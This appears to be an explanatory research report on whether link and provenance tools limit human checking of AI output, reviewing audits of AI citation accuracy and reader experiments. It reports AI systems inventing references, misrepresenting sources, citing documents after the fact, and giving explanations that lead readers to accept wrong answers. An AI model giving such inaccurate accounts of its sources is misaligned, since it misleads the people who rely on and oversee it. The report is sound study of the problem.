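# Are navigation and provenance tools the bottleneck in human oversight of AI outputs?

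## What it takes to check AI work, and the claim that tools are the limit

Human oversight of AI means people check what AI systems produce and can correct it, reject it or stop it. Much of that work is reading. Suppose an analyst in a transport ministry receives a 40-page report that an AI system wrote in a few minutes about a planned rail line. She can read all of it and still not be able to tell what any sentence is based on. The passenger forecast on page 12 would look the same whether it came from a government survey, a newspaper article, the system's own arithmetic or nothing at all.

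People already face this problem at work. Husain (2026), in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell*, describes a tool that reads a patient's medical records and drafts an expert opinion for a workers' compensation claim. In his sketch of the product, the draft is 52 pages long and draws on 18 records. The doctor is accountable for the draft and can trust it only by going back through the records, which can take as long as writing the report from scratch. Tate and Yang, in *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, describe the same imbalance in offices, where one employee with an AI tool can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes and an expert then spends hours correcting it.

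One diagnosis is that these readers can see the whole output but lack tools to quickly trace a statement to its source, or a summary to the detail behind it. If this is the main reason errors get through, better links, records and displays would improve oversight more than further disclosure would. Whether it is the main reason depends on what checking involves and where it usually fails.

### Terms

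*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out scientific research, cites work which found that current notions of oversight lack a common foundation. The definition above includes both checking AI work and having the power to act on the result, and a person may be able to do one but not the other.

Verification, more narrowly, means deciding whether a particular claim, step or change in an AI output is right. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader can check on its own, and one sentence often contains several. For example, "Ridership fell by 8% after the 2019 fare rise" includes a date and a percentage, and the percentage could be wrong even if the date is right.

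Provenance is the record of where a claim, number or piece of code came from and how people or programs produced it. A navigation tool is anything that takes a reader from a claim to what supports it, or from an overview to the relevant detail. Examples include footnotes and links that open a document at the right paragraph.

Overreliance is accepting wrong AI output that the person could have rejected. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it slightly more broadly, as accepting any incorrect output. The condition that the person could have rejected the output is worth keeping, because an analyst who had no way to tell that a forecast was wrong did not rely on it too much. She lacked evidence or knowledge, and urging her to be more careful would not help.

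### The cost of checking one claim

To check a claim, a reader has to find the evidence, read it, and judge whether it supports the claim. Navigation tools mostly reduce the effort of finding the evidence. They can also shorten the reading a little, for instance by highlighting a passage, but the reader still has to judge whether the evidence is sufficient.

Finding the supporting passage is a real obstacle even when a claim already has a citation, because a reference to a whole paper leaves much of the searching to the reader. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, surveyed 203 researchers with experience of peer review and asked what gets in their way when they check whether a manuscript's citations support its claims. Lack of time was the most common answer (87.7%), followed by difficulty finding the exact statement in the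 cited source (63.1%), mental effort (47.3%), an unfamiliar field (43.3%) and restricted access to the papers (40.4%). In response to an open question about which tools they would like, 35.5% asked for help locating the supporting passage, and 18.7% asked for help deciding whether the claim reflected its source faithfully. These are people's reports of their own difficulties with scientific manuscripts, and fewer than one in twenty of those invited completed the survey.

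The same weakness affects logs of AI agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as searching websites. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) labelled every step in 96 logs of web-browsing agents. The average log had 12.26 steps, of which only 3.09 held anything a person would need to trace or verify the answer. The rest were page loads, abandoned searches and failed attempts. A user with the full log can see everything the agent did, but about three quarters of the steps don't help her check the answer. A link to the website can also be of little help on its own. If the agent filtered and sorted a list of apartments, the link may open the unfiltered list, and the user has to redo the search before she can check anything.

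A hypothetical example shows how much time good links could save. Suppose the rail report contains 200 claims, and a reader needs 3 minutes to find the relevant passage for each and 1 minute to read and judge it. Checking them all would take more than 13 hours. If each claim had a link that opened the right passage, so that finding it took 10 seconds, the total would drop to just under four hours.

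That is a large saving, and most of what links can save. Reading and judging take 200 of the 233 minutes, so links that took no time to follow would save at most 33 minutes more. Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law: speeding up one part of a process helps less once the other parts take up most of the time.

The figure of 4 minutes per claim is at least realistic. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people fact-checked data-driven articles with a set of checking tools. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and 6.0 verdicts, or roughly 4 minutes per verdict, including time spent on claims that never received one. About one verdict in nine was "unverifiable". The averages do not separate time spent locating from time spent judging.

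The split between locating and judging is the least certain part of the illustration, and some researchers would reverse it. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) places the entire "human verification bottleneck" in comparing one AI summary with another and then correcting the better one. A lawyer given highlighted source text still has to do both. If locating took 1 minute and judging took 3, the same 10-second links would cut the total only from 800 minutes to about 633.

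### The chance of catching an error

Time is what checking costs. Its purpose is to catch errors, and a reader catches a wrong claim only if she checks it, if the link or search then leads her to the right evidence, and if she recognizes from that evidence that the claim is wrong. The chance of all this happening is a product:

chance of catching an error = (chance that she checks the claim) × (chance that the link leads to the right evidence, if she checks) × (chance that she recognizes the error, if she has the right evidence)

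Suppose again, for illustration, that the reader checks 30% of the wrong claims, 85% of the links lead to the right evidence, and she recognizes 80% of the errors when she sees that evidence. She then catches 0.3 × 0.85 × 0.8, or about 20%, of the wrong claims. In a report with ten wrong claims, that is about two.

| Change | Checked | Right evidence | Recognized | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
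| Perfect links | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Perfect recognition | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Twice as many claims checked | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| Every claim checked | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

When factors are multiplied, raising any one by a tenth raises the result by a tenth, but some factors have more room to improve. Links that are already right 85% of the time can improve by less than a fifth, while the share of claims that the reader checks could more than triple.

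It is useful to define the bottleneck as the factor whose improvement would catch the most additional errors for the time and money spent. Room for improvement alone doesn't make something a bottleneck, because some improvements are very expensive. Having an analyst check twice as many claims doubles the number of errors caught but may also double her hours. A program that repairs broken links catches fewer additional errors, but it might cost almost nothing per report.

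The best argument for tools is that they cut the time spent locating sources. At 4 minutes a claim, a reader who checks 60 of the 200 claims spends 240 minutes. With links that locate each source in 10 seconds, she could check all 200 in the same time. Even if the links were no more accurate, this could raise the share of claims checked (the first factor) from 0.3 to 1 and the chance of catching an error from 0.20 to 0.68, but only if she used the saved time to check more claims. If she checks the same 60 and stops after 70 minutes, she saves nearly three hours but catches no more errors than before. The benefit of faster links therefore depends heavily on which of these people actually do, and that can't be calculated from these figures.

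The formula is incomplete. A link to an irrelevant page may make a reader suspicious, which would help her catch the error another way. Checking every claim in a report won't reveal facts that the report omits. The factors can also affect each other.

Experiments show people failing at each of the points in the product. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a silent defect, one that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, though they readily noticed when the agent's code failed visibly. Some ran only generic checks, others never generated the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others had that evidence but misread it. A link to the right evidence would most help the people who never generated it.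 It would do little for people who didn't open the link or who misread the evidence.

The 0.8 for recognition may also be too high. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, which included factual questions and cases of deceptive or unsafe AI behaviour. On the items that an AI model got wrong, panels of three unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, while panels that saw three candidate answers from the AI, each with a short rationale, were right 20.6% of the time. Answering a question is a different task from comparing a claim with its source, and the design does not establish that the assistance caused the lower accuracy. If the unaided panels' 0.37 is used as a rough stand-in for the 0.8, the chance of catching an error falls from 0.20 to 0.09, and perfect links would raise it only to 0.11.

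The drop in accuracy on items where the model was wrong matters as much as the level. The same assistance was associated with accuracy 7.3 percentage points higher on items where the model was right, so an average over all items would have hidden most of the drop. A tool that puts AI-written support next to each claim could lead people to check more claims but recognize fewer errors in them.

### Who argues that tools are the limit

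The most ambitious version is "provenance tracing", one of the sketches in *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research organization concerned with the transition to advanced AI. It would let a reader trace any claim in a news article or AI answer through the chain of sources behind it. Software would break documents into single claims and tag each one as new or borrowed, and as fact or opinion. It would then follow the citations backwards, estimate the connections that an author left unstated, and score the reliability of each link, allowing for conflicts of interest and circular citations. Public databases would hold the results, and people could endorse or dispute individual links. The reader would see an expandable tree, or a one-screen digest of why a claim looks solid or contested.

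Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building these tools. But it expects errors to build up when language models work repeatedly on each other's output, and full coverage would be expensive. Tracing a claim back through an AI answer is easy when the system retrieves documents before it writes. Otherwise, tracing may require the cooperation of whoever runs the model. The larger doubt is that most people may not care enough to use the tools.

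In reply to that doubt, Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changed incentives rather than from each reader's checking, because people who know that others can easily expose a distortion will distort less. *A Full Epistemic Stack*, by writers whose work at the Future of Life Foundation has focused on the same subject, similarly concedes that most people, most of the time, will not trace a claim to its origins. But it argues that everyone will know they could, and that their AI assistants will trace claims more often than they do. This argument is plausible for public claims, where one careful reader can warn thousands, but much weaker for the rail report, which may have a single reader.

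*Designing AI factual claims for “easy verification”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, starts from that single reader. It says that chatbots already supply citation links, but that the links are a nuisance to open and people probably do so very rarely. It proposes that the AI answer with an exact quotation from a primary source, long enough to make its meaning clear, and name whoever wrote it. One click would expand the quotation into the full document with the passage highlighted, and a cheap second AI would confirm that the wording matches. In terms of the product above, the design makes checking so easy that it happens almost by itself, and it automates the part that needs no judgement.

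A commenter objected that this works only when the fact is already explicitly stated somewhere, and does not obviously extend to explanation, synthesis or original reasoning. The author agreed, and granted that these are most of what people want from language models. He proposed that the AI write its synthesis from retrieved sources, check the result against them, label its own inferences, and keep the sources no more than one step away. This helps readers check individual facts, but it helps less with a conclusion that rests on twelve sources, because a reader can confirm every quotation and still not know whether the conclusion follows. Another obstacle, raised by a different commenter, was that Claude's instructions on its website limited direct quotations to 15 words, apparently for copyright reasons.

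People who build AI products tend to argue from usability. In a 2025 talk, as recapped by the newsletter Latent Space, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described work with AI as a loop of generation and verification, in which the aim is to make verifying easy and fast. Husain names provenance as the common thread in the products he has helped to redesign and writes that with AI, "verification is the bottleneck." For the medical report, he advised the founder to stop generating a finished document and instead have the tool extract the relevant facts, link each one to its page in the patient's chart, and show where two examinations disagreed. The doctor would settle those disagreements before the tool assembled a draft. This design changes the order of the work as well as adding links. Husain's evidence is three products that he advised on, with sketches of better designs, and he reports no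 trial of whether users of the new versions catch more errors.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, describe the difficulty more broadly. In *Catching AI’s mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), an article carried by the Kansas Press Association, Georgia Tech cognitive engineer Karen Feigh uses "verification burden" to mean the mental effort of trying to regain authority over work that a person has partly handed to a system while remaining responsible for the result. Part of the burden is cognitive. A writer usually knows when a draft is finished, but a checker does not know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like, and so has no clear point at which to stop. Checking also takes time, because each error found starts a new round of correcting and rechecking. Motivation is a problem too, because an hour of checking may show only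 that nothing was wrong, and people grow less vigilant when a system is usually right. Links would reduce part of the time burden, but checkers would still not know when to stop.

None of these authors states the whole thesis that navigation and provenance tools are the bottleneck, though Husain comes close. The argument, pieced together from several of them, starts from the claim that AI systems now produce more than people can check. Much of the effort of checking goes into finding the evidence, and links and records can reduce that effort. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) gives a general form of this step, that the ability to verify depends on whether evidence is surfaced and traceable. The final step is that people will check more when checking takes less effort, and so will catch more errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives some support for this, citing studies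 in which participants engaged more when verification took less effort, but it also notes that nearly all the evidence on oversight it draws on is older than agents that work alone for long stretches. This final step is probably the most doubtful, and the writers most enthusiastic about tracing claims are among those who doubt it.

Other writers identify limits besides tools. Tate and Yang point to volume, since reviewers who cannot keep up sometimes let work through. *AI Debt*, a 2026 preprint, stresses that the burden of verification frequently falls on someone other than the person who used the AI, so those who could reduce it may have little reason to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of organizational design first and interfaces second. It asks whether overseers know that they may override the system, whether their training included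 cases with known errors, and whether an override counts against them when managers measure throughput. Oversight is also limited when readers lack the expertise to judge the evidence, or when companies withhold records, because links cannot give access to them.

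## Citations: how claims are linked to sources and how often the links hold

The worked example in the previous section assumed that 85% of links lead to the right evidence. Studies of real systems since 2023 have found rates from below 10% to about 90%. The rates vary partly because the systems differ and partly because the teams measured them in different ways.

### How a system attaches a citation

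Most systems look for sources before they write. They turn the user's question into a search and put the passages they find into the model's input. The model then writes an answer with markers that point to those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries at the top of its search results, work roughly this way. But the model can also write from what it learned in training and attach a marker to whichever passage seems to fit.

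Other systems write first and then search for matching sources, which also works for existing text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of the two approaches, by Saxena and colleagues, that found a consistent trade-off between how much of a text gets citations and how many of those citations are correct.

With either method, the reader usually gets only a pointer to the source, which doesn't show whether the sentence copies the source or draws a conclusion from it. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to supply that information. After each sentence of its answer, the model lists the document and the exact source sentence it relied on, and labels how the answer relates to the source. A "quotation" copies or closely paraphrases the source, a "compression" condenses information from one or more sentences, and an "inference"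 states a conclusion that follows from them. In the rail report, last year's passenger count might be a quotation, while a prediction that another fare rise would cut ridership would be an inference. The reader can use the label to decide how to check the sentence, since a quotation needs only a comparison of wording.

A model with 8 billion parameters was first trained to imitate 12,540 answers whose links human annotators had checked. It was then trained on another 5,256 questions, with a program rewarding answers that resembled the reference answer and reproduced the reference links. On held-out questions it scored 51.2 out of 100 for links that matched the reference in document, sentence and relation. The best of 14 other models scored 44.6 and GPT-5 scored 17.9, though these were only given instructions for the format and were not trained in it. When only the document had to match, the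 trained model scored 92.4, so it usually cited the right document but was much less reliable about the sentence and the relation. The models in general did much worse on inference links than on quotations, and inference links are also the hardest for a reader to check by eye.

### Precision and recall in a five-sentence answer

Two measures recur in the audits. As Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, define them, citation precision is the share of citations that fully or partly support the claim they are attached to, and citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support. Here is an invented answer about the rail line, with one claim per sentence:

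| Sentence | Cites | What the sources contain | Full support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The existing line carried 4.1 million passengers in 2024. | A | A gives this figure | Yes |
| Ridership fell by 8% after the 2019 fare rise. | B, C, D | B gives this figure; C and D concern other lines | Yes |
| The new line will cost €2.3 billion. | E | E gives a different cost | No |
| The region has the country's fastest growth in commuting. | none | | No |
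| Most residents along the route want the line. | F | F is a survey of one town on the route | Partly |

Three of the six citations (A, B and F) give at least partial support, so precision is 50%. Two of the five claims have full support, so recall is 40%.

Neither precision nor recall is enough alone. An answer that kept only citation A would have 100% precision but only 20% recall. A system can also raise recall by adding citations in the hope that one fits, but a reader checking the second sentence may then have to open C and D before reaching B.

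Small changes in the scoring rules also change the scores a lot. If partial support counts as failure, precision falls to 33%. If the auditor calculates precision for each cited claim and then averages the results, as Hwang and colleagues' benchmark does, precision rises to 58%. Leaving out the sentence without a citation raises recall to 50%, and also accepting partial support raises it to 75%. None of these numbers measures whether the claims are true, since Source E may be out of date and the €2.3 billion figure correct.

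### Sources that do not exist

A citation can fail because the source does not exist, because it exists but does not support the claim, or because it supports the claim but was not used to produce it. The first failure is the easiest to test for.

In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to open the web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to research questions. When an address failed, they looked it up in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the address as invented if the archive had no copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed. Depending on the system, 5–18% of addresses failed to open and 3–13% appeared to be invented. The archive is incomplete, so some of the "invented" pages may have been real.

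Deep research agents, which search over many steps and then write a long report, apparently invented 10.7% of the web addresses they cited, against 4.8% for models with ordinary web search. There were only two such agents, and Google's supplied nearly three quarters of their addresses. Google's agent apparently invented 13.3% of its addresses and OpenAI's 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the ordinary search models. All of these products were from 2024 and 2025.

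Dead links are also fairly easy to repair. The same researchers gave three newer models a small program that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0%, depending on the model, to below 1% for all three. The program could not classify another 10–20% of links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. A weaker model, GPT-5 nano, also ran the program but kept proposing links the program had already flagged.

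About 146,000 invented references nonetheless appeared in the preprints and journal articles of 2025, according to an estimate cited in *MuninAI* (2026). The rate seems to vary greatly by field and by task. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) had three models with downloadable weights answer unsolved biomedical questions using search tools, and found that only about 35 of their 4,863 citations, or 0.7%, had invented identifiers. Son and colleagues' earlier study of mathematical writing had put the share of invented references at about 54%. Even checking whether an identifier exists is easy to get wrong. Jeong's first attempt overstated the rate more than tenfold because it counted records as missing when databases had only temporarily refused the request.

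### Sources that exist but do not support the claim

In the best-known early audit, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) put 1,450 queries to four AI search engines and asked people to compare the answers with their citations. The citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) summarizes a 2025 study in which Wu and colleagues automated the comparison. Sources did not fully support 50–90% of responses from seven models, and about 30% of individual statements from GPT-4o with web search lacked support.

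Audits from 2026 show that links now usually open, and often lead to a page on the right subject, but those pages support the claims much less reliably. In Jeong's study, 4,649 citations led to real records. A language model read their titles and abstracts and judged that 15.9% did not support the claim. In one case, an AI system reported that a vaccine's efficacy had stayed at about 91% and linked the sentence to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly right, and the system named the correct trial in its text. A reader who followed the link would have wasted time and might have rejected a true claim.

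The 15.9% failure rate is a rough estimate. A judge from another company put it at 10.6%. The unweighted average of the three models' rates is about 30%, but DeepSeek-V4, which had the lowest rate, supplied 72% of the citations. Many more citations gave only partial support (the paper gives both 28.1% and 46.7%), and the paper did not count these as failures.

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models write cited reports on 130 research questions. Among the commercial models, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39–77% of the cited statements matched the page's content. A hurried reader who only glances at the page could therefore wrongly conclude that it supports the statement.

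More searching made the citations less accurate. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of statements that matched their cited source fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. Part of the drop may come from the audit's rule that when several sentences precede a citation, all of them must match the source, even if the model meant to cite it only for the last one. This rule is unlikely to explain all of GPT-5.4's 62-point drop.

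A source can support a claim and still be a poor reason to believe it. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange forums to ten models and judged 761,495 citations on whether the sentence was faithful to the cited page and whether the page was a suitable kind of source. Overall, 30.6% of citations misrepresented the source and 27.1% relied on an unsuitable one, such as a personal blog for a medical question. Some citations had both problems, but models that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other. GPT-5 misrepresented its source in 42.3% of citations but chose an unsuitable one in only 8.0%, while Claude Haiku's figures were 12.3% and 30.1%. Differences between companies explained 88–96% of the variation, which suggests that it comes more from their search systems than from the models.

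Google AI Overviews, the largest product, has had two audits this year. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in spring. They collected 7,583 AI Overviews, split them into 98,020 claims and compared each claim with the pages its overview cited. They found 11.0% of claims unsupported. The true figure could be as low as 5.3%, because they did not read cited social media and video pages, which may support some of those claims.

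The claims in that 11.0% fall into three groups, which differ in what a reader can learn by checking the citations. For 2.7% of all claims, a cited page contradicted the overview, so a reader who opens that page can see the error. For another 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other. For the remaining 7.0%, no cited page mentioned the claim, so a reader would learn that the evidence was missing but not whether the claim was true.

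*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September and got a much worse result. Its classifier found support for 47.1% of the cited statements, or an estimated 56.7% after correction for its known errors. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. Overviews with no citations were most common on high-risk questions (17.6%, against 6.4% on low-risk ones).

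The newest models also overstate their sources. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (November 2026) tested how six current systems describe earlier work when a user asks about a research question. The papers they cited were real, but three systems, Astra, Luna and Sonnet, described 18–24% of the moderately related papers they cited as near matches. Most of these errors appeared in answers that also acknowledged the question was still open, so a careful reader might have noticed the inconsistency.

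### Sources that did not produce the answer

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) illustrates the last kind of failure with a question about Germany's capital. A model that learned the answer in training writes "Berlin" and then cites a document containing that fact. The citation is correct but unfaithful, in the sense that the model would have given the same answer without the document.

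Reading the source can't reveal whether a model cited it by matching words, so researchers experiment on the model. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) improves a test by Wallat and colleagues. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one for each sentence. The researchers then copy four words from one of its sentences into a passage that it did not cite for that sentence, leave the passage with the real evidence in place, and ask the question again. If the citation moves to the altered passage, the model was matching words. In one run, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode summary.

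The citation moved for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Three versions of the model trained further with rewards for correct answers did no better. All four models were small (7 billion parameters), and larger ones may behave differently. The test can also miss citations added as an afterthought, since these could stay in place.

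Other evidence also suggests that citing and answering are partly separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), whom *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also summarizes, examined a model's internal workings and found that whether the model attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health overviews against physicians' criteria and found practically no relation between how well the citations supported an overview and how accurate it was. Overviews with no citations scored about the same as the rest. Gemini, which generated the overviews, may draw mostly on what it learned in training, but the study could not rule out other explanations, such as poor or outdated sources.

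A good source can help the analyst in the transport ministry check whether the passenger forecast is right, even if the system found the source after producing the forecast. But citations are weak evidence of how the system arrived at the forecast, or of whether it used the same method for ten other numbers. To learn that, she needs a record of what the system actually used.

### Which part of a system introduces the error

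A deep research system usually consists of several agents. One searches, another takes notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. Each can lose or distort something that the others got right. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors back through three open-source systems. For a faulty sentence in the final report, their method checks whether the material given to the agent that wrote it supported the sentence, and whether that agent carried the citations over. If the agent did nothing wrong, the method repeats the test on the agent that supplied the material.

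Citation recall was 58.7% in Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in MS-Agent and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator. About 30% of the orchestrator's errors were statements that its inputs did not support. The rest were citation errors, in which the statement matched material the orchestrator had received, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material had arrived without one. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, 95% of errors were unsupported content, often a precise statistic attached to a source that does not contain it.

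AI-Q is some of the better evidence that provenance is the bottleneck. Much of what its readers could not verify had a basis inside the system, but the link to it was missing from the output. Better record-keeping could restore such links. Most of what readers could not verify in TrajectoryKit had no basis to link to, so better links would at best make the invented claims easier to spot.

Agents that handled one document at a time made few mistakes. AI-Q's extracts from single pages were faulty 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for its summaries of several pages. So the researchers tried giving the orchestrator the extracts instead of another agent's notes. In a separate trial, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised recall from 64.5% to about 70% on 50 questions and precision by 3 to 7 points, with no visible loss of quality. The standard errors on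 recall were 3 to 4 points, so the gain in recall could be partly luck.

### Why scores from different audits cannot be compared

| Audit | Text checked | Evidence it had to match | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Single claims, mostly on trending topics | Any page cited in the overview | 89.0% |
| Jeong | Claims about unsolved biomedical questions | Title and abstract of the cited paper, at least in part | 84.1% |
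| Seo and colleagues | Sentences answering forum questions | The cited page | 69.4% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Statements answering health questions | A page cited for that statement | 56.7% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Sentences in research reports | The cited page | 39–77% |

The results in this table are not comparable enough to rank. Xu and colleagues and Agnoli and colleagues audited the same product, AI Overviews, six months apart, and one audit found nearly four times as many failures as the other. Topic alone does not explain the gap. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims on health searches, although they had only 74 health overviews.

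The questions were very different, however. Xu and colleagues used short trending searches, about half of them about sport, while Agnoli and colleagues used long, conversational questions that came with physicians' grading criteria. In the spring audit, a claim passed if any page cited in the overview supported it, even if the link beside the claim led elsewhere. In the September audit, the supporting page had to be one that Google had cited for that statement. The teams also used different judges. Agnoli and colleagues' classifier was stricter than human coders, accepting 54% of a sample of 100 statements, but the coders accepted only 67%, which is still far below 89%.

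Papers also sometimes misreport what a cited number measures. Xu and colleagues cite Wu and colleagues' range of 50–90% as a share of statements, but it is a share of whole responses. The two measures aren't interchangeable, because a response with 20 statements fails if any one of them does.

How much readers would gain from better links depends on which audit is used. The previous section's formula assumes that the reader checks 30% of wrong claims and recognizes 80% of the errors when she has the right evidence. If links are right 89% of the time, she catches 21% of wrong claims. If they are right 57% of the time, she catches 14%. Perfect links would raise either figure to 24%, a gain of about 3 points in the first case and 10 in the second. These estimates are rough because the audits cover all claims, while the formula covers only wrong ones. The audits also count a link as a failure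 when the cited page contradicts a wrong claim, even though that page would help the reader catch the error.

### How far automated judges agree with people

People can't check 761,495 citations by hand, so nearly all of these figures depend on the judgments of a language model or a classifier. Researchers usually test this judge on a small sample labelled by people, and in some tests the agreement is very high. Xu and colleagues' judge matched the human label on 98 of 100 claims, although the annotators worked from the references the judge had picked out. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) compared a judge with two people on 70 clinical claims, each paired with a quotation. The judge agreed with one person on 91% of the claims and with the other on 89%, and the two people agreed with each other on 91%.

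Agreement is lower elsewhere. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), several judges agreed with one annotator on 80–90% of 102 claims, and the strictest judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted. Hirsch and colleagues' method, which also had to identify the type of error, matched people's judgments on 76% of 50 sentences. People also often disagree with each other on broader questions. When Hwang and colleagues had experts rank whole scientific reports by preference, the experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time and with the automated scores 51.6% of the time.

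Judge models can also agree with each other more than with people. Jeong measured this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.755 between the two judge models, but only 0.29 and 0.51 when they were checked against people without medical training. Those people flagged fewer citations than the models did. It is unknown whether doctors would agree more with them or with the models.

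Even a judge that is right 90% of the time can nearly double the reported failure rate. If 10 of 100 citations are bad and the judge misclassifies 10% of both the good and the bad ones, it will flag 9 bad citations and 9 good ones, and report a failure rate of 18%. Comparisons between models within one audit are less affected, as long as the judge errs about equally on all of them. When Agnoli and colleagues corrected for their classifier's errors, the 95% interval around their 56.7% ran from 45% to 69%.

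A judge that is too inaccurate to measure how often citations hold may still be useful for screening them before a reader sees them. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, independent checks rejected 26 of 38 claims that a supplied paper was a near match for the question. When the systems checked their own claims, they rejected 21 of those 26 and 3 of the 12 correct ones.

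## Passages, quotations and explanations: which evidence helps a reader catch errors

Suppose the analyst in the transport ministry clicks on a citation and the link works. She might see the whole source, a few paragraphs from it, or an AI's explanation of why the claim is right. Which one she sees affects how long she needs to read it and whether she recognizes a wrong claim, which is the last factor in the first section's formula.

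### A document, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared these three kinds of evidence. They had an AI system extract facts from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place, what it found and what it recommended. The system then wrote plausible but false versions of these answers. 162 members of the public each judged 15 answers from a mixture in which about 30% were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw only the three paragraphs whose words best matched the answer, and a third saw only an explanation by a language model.

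The researchers excluded responses from people who had mostly not opened the evidence, so the results describe readers who do open it and don't measure whether people would do so unprompted.

| Evidence shown | Seconds per answer | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full document | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | about 74% | about 9% |
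| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | about 81% | about 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | about 40% | about 2% |

Passages cut the time per answer by 28% and explanations by 45%, and overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But people with explanations accepted 86.5% of the answers, when only 70% were right.

The last two columns follow from the accuracy and acceptance figures. Let *a* be the share of right answers that readers accept and *d* the share of wrong answers that they catch. Then:

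accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives accuracy − acceptance = 0.6*d* − 0.3. For the explanation group the difference is −0.057, so *d* is about 0.40. These estimates come from rounded averages, but they agree with the paper's own test, which found that people with explanations were significantly less accurate on wrong answers than either of the other groups.

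Overall accuracy hides this difference because it counts both kinds of mistake equally. Out of 100 answers, readers with explanations would miss about 18 of the 30 wrong ones and reject only 1 of the 70 right ones, for 19 mistakes in total. Readers with passages would miss about 6 wrong answers and reject 11 right ones, for 17 mistakes. For someone whose job is to find errors, catching 12 more wrong answers matters much more than rejecting 10 more right ones, because she can check a rejected answer again, but a wrong answer she accepts goes into the report.

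The problem gets worse as AI systems improve. If only 10% of the answers were wrong and readers behaved as before, overall accuracy would be about 92% with explanations, 89% with the document and 84% with passages. Explanations would give the highest accuracy even though their readers would still miss 60% of the errors.

Explanations let a reader check more answers in the same time, but this does not seem to make up for the errors she misses. In an hour, she could judge about 79 answers with the document and catch roughly 17 wrong ones. With passages she could judge about 109 and catch roughly 26, and with explanations about 142 and catch roughly 17. She would also approve far more wrong answers with explanations than with the document. The estimate is rough, partly because the researchers timed only the judgements that people got right.

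Readers given explanations would have had no warning that anything was wrong. They were about as confident in their own judgements as the other readers. They trusted the explanations no more than the other groups trusted the document or the passages, but they trusted the AI that had produced the answers more (5.4 on a 7-point scale, against 4.1 and 4.3).

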